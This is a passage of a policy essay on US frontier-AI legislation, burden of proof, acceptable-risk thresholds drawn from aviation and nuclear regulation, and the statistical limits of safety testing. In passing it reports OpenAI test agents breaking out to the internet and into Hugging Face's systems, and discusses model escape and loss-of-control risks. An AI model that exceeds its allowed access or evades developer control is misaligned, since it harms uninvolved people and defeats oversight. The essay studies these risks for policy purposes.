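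LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, and Trahan is now rewriting it. Much of the argument is about state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft by the same two sponsors that would have restricted state laws for three years. The July bill would indefinitely bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline that would leave stronger state laws in force. She had not released the full text by 29 November.

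According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also widen the duty to report incidents, and would make developers disclose any recursive self-improvement (the use of AI systems to build their successors with little human involvement) and submit it to audits. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. As reported, none of the changes would move the burden of persuasion to developers. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Trahan will have to reintroduce hers in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. President Trump, who would have to sign it, has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

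Senators have discussed a "duty of care" for AI developers. In ordinary negligence law, this means taking the precautions that a reasonable company would take. Such a duty could apply from training onwards, but courts usually enforce it after somebody has been harmed. The injured person then has to prove that the company failed to take those precautions, which often requires evidence that only the company holds.

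### What the developers propose

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law would require severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports, and would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's body for testing frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists as separate obligations what are really steps in a sequence, and that the most important steps depend on prerequisites it leaves unstated. For instance, transparency reports can be comparable only after someone decides what every company must measure and how. Until then, a company could comply by measuring whatever suited it.

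In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also published a framework calling for developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose the results (Anthropic, 2026). It later turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

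The threshold in the bill described by Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* concerns the size of the risk. A judge could act before anyone had died, although the headline could suggest otherwise. The criticism that the conditions are narrow is still fair, because the government would have to persuade a court that a rare and extreme event was close, using evidence about a system that the developer knows far better.

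On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much more. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and rules on the pace of development. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, quotes him as saying that the state should be able to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to society. This power would reach much further than the one in Anthropic's draft bill, because an unacceptable risk need not be imminent.

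He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Much as under the 1938 drug law, the regulator would have a fixed time to review the model and could extend the wait if necessary, after which the developer could go ahead. His rule on pace comes closest to requiring developers to show that their systems are safe. He considers capping the computing power that companies use for research, but according to ПРАЙМ he prefers to prohibit models that reach certain capabilities without a matching improvement in safety, because this rewards companies for making their models safer instead of just slowing them down.

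Anthropic has begun to follow some of this voluntarily. It plans to try a 14-day waiting period, which is shorter than the one Amodei wants in law (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). It has also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As with GPT-6.1 Astra, the developer decides how long to wait and could change its mind.

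Several politicians think that even a strict version of Amodei's plan would be too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September that would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal agency to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). OpenAI's agents did that in July, so the bill may cover models that already exist.

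| Rule or proposal | Strongest safety duty before harm occurs | Earliest stage it covers | Who must make the case for stopping a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclose | Internal use | Neither law lets the state block a release | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclose | Release, for model reports | As above | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
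| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and reduce risks | Mainly release | European Commission | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Assess, with outside verification for the largest developers | Internal use | Secretary of Commerce | In committee; rewrite under way |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Assess | Release | Commerce Department, before a judge | Private draft |
| Amodei's principles | Demonstrate, above set capabilities | Training | Government, except where the pace rule applies | Outline in an essay |

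Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, claims that the federal government already holds back some releases based on criteria it has not stated. Outsiders can hardly check this, because they have no stated criteria to compare decisions with. If the claim is true, the United States has a form of approval without the public standard, deadline and right of appeal that make drug approval tolerable. Companies would also have no way to know what evidence to gather.

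### The case for putting the burden on developers

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Article 55 do not make a developer prove that its model is safe enough before using or releasing it. Many AI researchers think the law should. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, registration and possibly licences for releasing or even training frontier models. In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues called for "affirmative safety", which would require the developer of a high-risk system to make a positive case that its risks stay below set limits. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in *Science* the same year that developers should have to demonstrate safety, as companies in other dangerous industries do. Stuart Russell wants developers to show with high confidence that their systems will not cross certain lines, such as copying themselves or breaking into other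 computers.

These writers differ on the details, but their case needs roughly five premises:

1. A frontier model could do severe harm, some of it irreversible, to people who never agreed to the risk.
2. The developer knows more about the model than anyone else and can find out more at the lowest cost.
3. Some of the harm may come during training or testing, or soon after release, so the evidence has to come first.
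4. Competition gives developers reasons to skip the evidence, or to go ahead without waiting for it.
5. When the evidence is inconclusive, wrongly letting a model go ahead does more damage than wrongly holding it back.

If all five conditions hold, a developer should have to show that the risk is acceptable before each risky step, and wait if it cannot. The possibility of severe harm is the least disputed condition here, since even Anthropic's narrow draft assumes it. The other four face serious objections.

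The developer may know more about its model than anyone else, but it still cannot explain or predict much of what the model does. Critics therefore say that requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban. Russell largely accepts this. Nobody would let a company run a nuclear power station without showing that it was safe just because its engineers found the reactor too complicated to analyse, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently.

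A less drastic reply is that the required evidence should depend on what the developer plans to do. OpenAI could not have shown that its research model would never misbehave, but it could have run its hacking tests on machines with no physical route to the internet and let an inspector check them. The objection has more force for the public release of a model that millions of people will use in unforeseen ways. A regulator would have to accept less than proof there, and Congress should decide what evidence is enough before it passes the law, or the agency will decide by itself whether frontier AI is legal.

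Requiring approval could protect the leading companies from competition, because large companies can more easily afford to gather the evidence. A threshold answers part of this objection. Most of the FRONTIER Act's safety duties begin only once a company has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. For a company that had just reached the spending threshold, $20 million for evidence would add 2% to that spending, which would hardly keep it out of the market.

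Delay could do more damage than cost, especially if existing models were exempt. The 1938 drug law exempted many drugs already on the market, and a similar exemption for AI would let the leaders keep selling their old models while challengers waited for permission. A regulator could avoid this by reviewing old models on a timetable, much as the FDA later did with old drugs. If the leading companies saw approval mainly as a way to shut out rivals, they would presumably be lobbying for it. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft mostly offer disclosure and testing, and under Anthropic's draft the government would have to prove the danger. This is only weak evidence that the companies don't see approval that way, because Amodei's latest essay is an exception and companies can have other motives.

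Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, favoured letting companies try out and revise safety commitments before governments made them binding, because early rules may write bad science into law. The July bill illustrates the danger. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and lets an official raise that figure but not lower it. Yet the same clause directs the official to take account of advances in efficiency, which allow developers to reach a given level of ability with less computation. If a company used 10^25 operations to build a model as dangerous as today's best, the official could not bring it within the law.

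Legislators can avoid much of this by fixing the burden of proof in the statute and leaving the methods to regulations. The 1962 amendments required well-controlled studies without specifying their design, and the FDA has revised its expectations ever since. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires a yearly review of its rules on safety frameworks. But by 1962 doctors had been running randomised trials for more than a decade, so Congress could demand a kind of evidence that already existed. AI has no method as well established, and an agency that demanded one too early might get a lot of paperwork that showed little about safety. Yet developers have little commercial reason to invent such a method while they lose nothing by lacking it. Karnofsky's objection is therefore a better argument for flexible methods than for leaving the burden of proof where it is.

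Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for regulating large developers as organisations, prefers to let the courts deal with harm after it happens. His proposal in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* would require developers to disclose how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks, but would not regulate development itself. People who suffered harm could sue under existing law, and states could not pass certain kinds of AI law for three years. This approach is attractive because nobody has to guess in advance which dangers are real, and developers remain free to experiment.

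Liability works best when the harm is limited and a victim can identify who caused it. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in, and no user had done anything wrong, so a rule about use would have applied to nobody. After a disaster on the scale the federal bills describe, a lawsuit might bankrupt the developer without compensating most of the victims. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say that rules about models and rules about uses may both fail to address the most distinctive risks of frontier development. Liability can also be combined with a requirement to prove safety in advance. Amodei would keep companies liable for harm even when they had followed the new safety rules, according to InfoCom, so passing an inspection would not excuse them from further care.

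**Will developers hold back without a law?** OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned release, in a fiercely competitive market, which counts against the premise about competition. But less than three months earlier, under the same laws, it had restarted its hacking tests even though some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet. OpenAI may have been more cautious in September because it had by then been through the Hugging Face incident. When a company learns caution from its own accidents, part of the harm falls on the public, and a competitor may not learn from them at all.

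Peltzman's figures are a reason not to assume that going ahead is always worse than waiting. Delay can do great harm, and people may die if a model would have helped to find a treatment. Amodei also worries that a full pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Going ahead is worse only where the possible harm is much greater than the loss from waiting. That is easy to show for a test that removes a model's safeguards and sets it to work on breaking into computers. A week's delay costs the developer a little money, while a model that escapes can harm people who have nothing to do with the test, so it makes sense to require outside approval. It is much harder to show for a routine update to a model that has been in public use for a year, so a duty to assess the change and keep the evidence ready for inspection would probably be enough.

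## How much risk is acceptable

A rule that makes developers prove their models are safe enough means little until somebody specifies how safe is enough. Aircraft crash and reactors leak, but governments allow aviation and nuclear power because they have decided, more or less openly, what rate of accidents is acceptable.

Regulators mostly use three kinds of standard. A ceiling forbids any activity whose risk exceeds a fixed level. A duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" makes the operator keep adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. A weighing test allows an activity if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms.

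### Ceilings

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the best-known ceiling, which comes from American aviation. The chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. According to the regulator's guidance, airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. New designs were to do no worse, so all their systems together could cause at most one disaster per ten million flight hours. Officials then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each bring it down, and gave each a hundredth of that allowance. The ceiling applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft, and it is based on a crash rate that passengers already tolerated.

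The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined acceptable risk relative to the other risks people face. Under the safety goals it adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's chance of dying in an accident. That chance was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the most that reactors should add is 5 in 10 million a year. Nobody can observe a risk this small directly, so the commission also uses a benchmark for core damage, in which the fuel overheats badly enough to break down. The benchmark is one such accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. If all of America's 94 or so reactors only just met it, the country could expect a core damage accident about every 106 years. These figures are goals rather than legal limits on each plant. Koessler and colleagues note that the commission uses them to judge whether the industry needs new requirements.

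British regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for the public. They regard a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. They have a separate limit for large accidents, because limits on individual risk don't account for whether people die separately or together. If 10,000 people each run a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of dying in separate accidents, about one of them dies each year. If they instead face a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill them all, the average is the same, but all 10,000 could die at once. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its chance of happening exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

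### As low as reasonably practicable

Between Britain's upper and lower limits, operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The courts explained this phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after the side of an underground roadway fell on a miner and killed him. The Coal Board argued that propping up every roadway in its mines would cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith replied that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Board had to prove the disproportion and had not done so, so the miner's widow won.

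A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents, though how much more is a matter of judgement. A British regulator once suggested to a public inquiry that costs might reach three times the benefit for risks to workers, and ten times for high risks to the public. Koessler and colleagues report complaints that the principle is vague, makes companies too cautious and stifles innovation. The principle also has an advantage over a ceiling on risk, because a company cannot stop once it has reached a target and has to adopt a cheaper safeguard when somebody invents one.

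### Weighing benefit against risk

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as precautions adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill sets no maximum probability for any harm.

The test would also apply to few companies. It governs the work of licensed outside verifiers, and a developer would have to hire them only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years and had more than $5 billion in revenue. Other large developers would set their own "risk thresholds" for deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability, and would have to publish them.

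Decisions about acceptable risk should take benefits into account, since a society that ignored them would have no aircraft or reactors. But the bill does not specify whether the benefits must go to the people who bear the risk, or what alternative to measure them against. If an older, safer model already provides nine tenths of the value, a new one adds only the last tenth, and a verifier who credited the new model with the full value would accept ten times as much risk.

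### The same model under each standard

Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion of benefit and has a 1% chance, over a year's use, of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. A safeguard costing $100 million would halve the chance of that harm. Suppose the highest acceptable chance of a disaster this size is 1 in 10,000 a year.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
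|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Weighing test | Allowed | Allowed |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Forbidden | Allowed, if no other worthwhile safeguard remains |
| Ceiling of 1 in 10,000 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The developer passes the weighing test without buying the safeguard, because the $50 billion in benefits exceeds the $10 billion in expected harm. The safeguard would still be worth buying, since it costs $100 million and prevents $5 billion of expected harm, but the bill's definition requires only that the benefits outweigh the risk. The British duty would require the developer to buy the safeguard, because it is worth 50 times its cost. To get under the ceiling, the developer would need seven safeguards that each halved the remaining chance.

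The standards also differ in how much they depend on the 1% estimate. Suppose the true chance could be anything from 0.1% to 10%. The expected harm then lies between $1 billion and $100 billion, and the weighing test gives opposite answers at the two ends. The other standards give the same answer across the whole range. Even at 0.1%, the safeguard prevents $500 million of expected harm and costs $100 million, and the model's risk is still ten times the ceiling. With different numbers, the ceiling's answer could be the one that changes. But a weighing test needs decent estimates of both benefit and harm, and a company keen to release a model has reason to overestimate the benefit and underestimate the harm.

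### What developers use in place of probabilities

The European Union's code of practice leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. For every "systemic" risk, a company that signs the code must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its own model has not reached. Probability estimates are optional. When the company judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed some of the model's ability, the model improves later, or people get round the safeguards.

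OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the code and California's law, has three tiers for hacking. A model in the lowest tier gives about as much help as public sources do, or assists with known methods of attack. In the middle tier, it removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In the top tier, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI has similar tiers for weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, though it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has none yet for manipulating public opinion.

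To leave a safety margin, OpenAI treats the ability a model shows in a single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, and stricter than waiting for proof of danger.

However, an outsider cannot tell from the tiers how much risk OpenAI accepts. The company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from hacking, weapons and loss of control, but its framework includes none of these estimates. The framework's threshold for severe harm is about the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but it doesn't state what probability of such harm the company would tolerate. OpenAI could still release a model in the top tier if it judged the safeguards sufficient. Two companies could have identical tiers even if one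 accepted a hundred times as much risk as the other.

### Deriving capability thresholds from risk

Koessler and colleagues want to connect capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra precautions, to risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a disaster, not how likely the disaster was. They propose that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is tolerable, then build a risk model that traces how a capability could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of capability at which the risk becomes too great.

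For instance, a government might tolerate one extra successful attack on a regional power grid per 1,000 years because of a certain model. Suppose analysts estimate that 20 criminal groups would try to use the model for this each year, and that the developer's safeguards would stop 18 of them. To stay within the limit, the model could raise each remaining group's annual chance of success by at most 1 in 2,000. The capability threshold would be the level of hacking skill at which tests indicated a bigger increase. If the safeguards stopped only ten groups, the maximum increase would fall to 1 in 10,000, and the developer would have to set a lower capability threshold.

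These numbers are invented, and real analysts would struggle to find better ones. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates for AI are still very unreliable. They add that AI has too many uses for any risk model to cover every route to harm, and that a company facing a numerical limit has a reason to produce estimates that fall just below it. Somebody must also decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on precautions and what to do about uncertainty.

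They still think risk thresholds are worth having. A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that they are acceptable. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also shows whether a company is being stricter about biological weapons than about hacking. And a limit on risk leaves companies free to find better safeguards, whereas a list of required measures may soon be out of date. They recommend letting risk thresholds inform capability thresholds without fully determining them, basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, and giving risk estimates more weight as they improve.

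Stating risk estimates openly seems right for now, because critics can then dispute even a bad estimate of how many groups would attack a power grid. The danger is that people will mistake "1 in 2,000" for a measurement once it is in a regulation.

### Russell's ceiling for extinction

Stuart Russell testified in December 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that humanity would accept a risk of extinction from AI of about 1 in 100 million per year. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he argued that the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and the like. In an interview that month, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reached a similar figure by reasoning that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, extinction should be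 ten to a hundred times rarer. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

The nuclear figure used as a starting point is doubtful. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports Russell as saying that European plants must keep their risk of failure below 1 in 10 million a year. But the American benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers suggested 1 in 100,000 even for new plants. Russell's figure is closer to Britain's objective for nuclear accidents that kill at least 100 people.

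The acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on which existing safety standard one starts from. If extinction should be ten times rarer than the American benchmark for reactor core damage, the ceiling is 1 in 100,000 a year. Britain's limit for accidents that kill 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year. If that limit is tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, the ceiling for eight billion people is about 1 in 800 billion a year. The two ceilings differ by a factor of eight million.

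Russell's estimate of the present danger has even less support. The same interview compares his ceiling with industry leaders' estimates of the odds of catastrophe: 25% from Dario Amodei, 20% from Musk and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai. These are guesses about catastrophic harm, which is broader than extinction, and they are not yearly figures. Spread evenly over 25 years, 25% comes to about 1.1% a year, roughly a million times Russell's ceiling. Russell testified that he did not know what such estimates were based on, beyond people's best judgement.

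Russell's conclusion holds despite most of these objections. If Pichai's 10% were spread over a century, the risk would still be about 0.1% a year, a hundred times more than even the ceiling of 1 in 100,000. Somebody who thinks the leaders are wildly wrong can reject the comparison, but would then need other evidence that the risk is low. Russell argued in his testimony that nothing these leaders say gives a reason to think the risk is anywhere near as low as 1 in 100 million.

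A limit on extinction risk is also of little direct use to an inspector assessing a particular model. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum, calls "safe" too ill-defined to serve as a legal requirement, so it proposes starting with lines that a system must never cross. More recently, Russell asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV. The two proposals complement each other, since an official can check whether a model breaks into other computers, and the limit on extinction risk gives a reason for such a strict rule.

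### Can the numbers carry over?

Engineers calculate the one-in-a-billion figure from the failure rates of an aircraft's parts. Measuring it directly would mean flying an aircraft for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. If a hydraulic pump fails once in 100,000 hours, and a backup fails equally often for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. The method needs records of how often each part fails, physics that explains how failures spread, and a design that stays the same long enough for the records to apply.

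A frontier model offers almost none of this. Its parameters have no individual failure rates. A flaw in one copy is present in every copy, so a thousand agents running the same model do not fail independently. Developers replace their models within months. People also deliberately look for inputs that make a model misbehave, which they don't do with pumps.

Aviation regulators don't apply the method to ordinary software either. Software does not wear out, and a mistake in it will cause the same failure whenever the right conditions arise. So regulators assign it no failure rate, and require more rigorous development and checking the worse the consequences of an error would be. This approach depends on judging those consequences correctly. For the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct a malfunction of its new flight-control software, so it did not class the malfunction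 as catastrophic, and the strictest requirements did not apply. The malfunction contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

Nuclear regulation also began without good estimates of how likely an accident was. In 1957, the year America's first full-scale nuclear power station started up, government scientists estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage, but they declined to calculate its probability. The experts they consulted guessed anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor each year. Guesses about the risk from AI also vary widely. Officials licensed reactors anyway. They required designers to show that a plant would survive certain assumed accidents and to put reactors inside strong containment buildings, and they preferred sites away from cities.

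The first full calculation of reactor risk, published in 1975, put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics said it understated the uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and at least five cores had melted, three of them at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, though the total includes Soviet designs that America would never have licensed.

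This history suggests that regulators can act on AI before they can measure its risks, but it is a poor argument for borrowing the nuclear numbers. Early nuclear officials managed without probabilities because they could limit the harm from an accident, which became harder as reactors grew. By the late 1960s their advisers doubted that a containment building would hold after a large core had melted. The nearest equivalent for AI is to limit what a model can access, with several layers of protection, but these limits may also fail to keep up with larger systems.

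Researchers on AI governance often draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Most concern weapons, arms races and treaties. A newer group covers domestic safety rules, and several of these works recommend that developers or regulators set acceptable levels of risk in advance. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic, but her review could hardly show whether the optimism is justified, because it included only works that used a nuclear case to make recommendations for AI.

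Critics reply that software is intangible, changes quickly and mostly comes from private companies. Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful even if the two fields differ, because it can supply concepts, draw attention to past mistakes and make ambitious policies thinkable. That is a fair defence of borrowing the idea of a risk limit that no benefit can justify exceeding, or the duty to keep reducing risk below it, but not of borrowing the figures. A figure of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years is meaningful because engineers can define core damage and count the ways it can happen. They can't do either for a model's escape from human control.

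### Who may accept the risk

Mountaineers may risk their own lives for enjoyment, but not other people's. British regulators make a similar distinction when they tolerate ten times as much risk for workers at an industrial plant, who know about the danger and are paid to face it, as for people who live nearby. Hugging Face's customers were more like the residents than the workers, because they did not know about the test that put their data at risk and would have gained nothing from its success.

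When OpenAI decides that a remaining risk is acceptable, it accepts that risk largely on other people's behalf. Its managers may be sincere, but they keep much of the benefit and bear only part of the harm. They may not feel free to choose. The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* reports that Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop racing but think their investors would dismiss them if they stopped alone. He calls it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone's lives.

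Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, and suggest consulting the public, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did over its safety goals. The decision would be more obscure under the FRONTIER Act. Each verifier would submit its own plan for judging whether a developer's precautions were adequate, and a Commerce Department official would approve the plan. Those plans would determine how much risk Americans had to live with, without a vote by any elected official.

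Congress has voted on how much risk is acceptable before. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited total compensation for a nuclear accident to $560 million, most of it from the government, although government scientists thought the damage could reach $7 billion. Legislators decided in public that nuclear power was worth the risk and that victims of the worst accidents would go largely uncompensated. Whether or not that was a good decision, voters knew who had made it and could vote them out.

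Even Congress represents only Americans, but an AI system can do harm in any country with an internet connection. A disaster on the scale Russell has in mind would kill people who had no vote on the risk and no share of the profits. No one can ask them all for consent, and giving each of them a veto would forbid almost everything. When harm could spread that far, the case for a strict ceiling on risk is much stronger than the case for weighing risks against benefits, because the promised benefits would go mainly to people other than those harmed.

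## What testing can and cannot establish

A ceiling on risk is useful only if someone can tell whether a system is below it. A developer can try to find out by running the system many times and counting the failures. How much the developer learns this way depends on how rare the failures are and how closely the tests resemble real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that gives a clean run at least a 5% chance satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this largest p is about 3/n.

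After n clean trials, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none of them dies of it, the drug could still kill one patient in 1,000. This is one reason medicines regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug.

Aviation's target is no more than one catastrophic failure of each kind per billion flight hours. To demonstrate this by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 340 years.

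If a chatbot handles 300,000 test prompts without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails no more than once in 100,000 uses. If people use it a billion times a day, it could still fail 10,000 times a day. That might not matter if the failures are rude replies, but it would matter a great deal if they are working recipes for a nerve agent.

Computer scientists worked through this problem in the early 1990s, as airliners came to depend on software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years for the first one.

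Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as they found it and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if such trends continued to the target, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before.

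Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They calculated how confident someone who starts with no opinion about a program should be after it has run without failure for a time t₀. The probability that it survives a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. An even chance of another billion hours without failure would therefore require observing a billion failure-free hours first.

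An observer can accept less testing only if they already have strong grounds for confidence in the program. A developer's good record is one such ground, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it is weaker than it looks. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, after five safe models there is a one in seven chance that the sixth will be unsafe. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones, and frontier developers try to make each new model different.

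AI developers can test on a scale that aircraft engineers could not, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Three billion test prompts would equal only three days' use of a service that handles a billion prompts a day. If none of them produced a failure, the developer could expect at most about one failure a day in use. But someone has to check the outputs, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes much longer than producing them. AI developers usually leave the checking to another model. If that model detects only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n.

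Even with more computing power, testing can't show that a model meets the strictest safety targets. If a country tolerated a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that a model would cause a disaster, testers would need to observe the equivalent of 30,000 years of use without a disaster to show that the model met that limit.

### How aviation answered

Aviation regulators responded by judging how engineers write software as well as how it performs. The FAA's guidance on aircraft system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, states that exhaustively testing a complex system may be impossible because nobody can determine all its possible states, or impractical because it would require too many tests. Manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and code.

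For software, the details are in an industry standard called DO-178C, which sets 26 objectives for software whose failure would have minor effects and 71 for software whose failure could be catastrophic. At the strictest level, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and run tests showing that each condition in a decision can, by itself, change that decision's outcome.

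Littlewood and Strigini have long objected to this answer. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall summarising the standard's position as requiring a very low failure probability and then, since nobody could prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some engineers took their argument to mean that regulators are right not to ask for a demonstration of a one-in-a-billion failure rate, since nobody can provide one. Littlewood and Strigini reply that regulators should then admit that their confidence is limited, and either keep the system out of service or openly accept a less demanding target, at least at first. They also complain that after 20 years the industry had collected little hard evidence on how well its recommended practices worked. For example, nobody recorded how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

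Airliners still have an excellent safety record, partly because of pilots, backup systems and decades of small changes to proven designs. Frontier AI has little of this. Its developers also can't easily adopt the process standards used for aircraft software, because no identifiable group of a model's parameters implements a written requirement, so there is nothing to trace the requirement to. A developer can document its data, graders and internal reviews, but nobody yet knows how much good documentation of this kind reduces failures. Developers therefore have to rely more on testing for AI than they would for aircraft software, although AI fits the assumptions behind the rule of three much less well.

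### Tests that resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials come from the same mix of situations as real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure measured in one setting into a figure for another.

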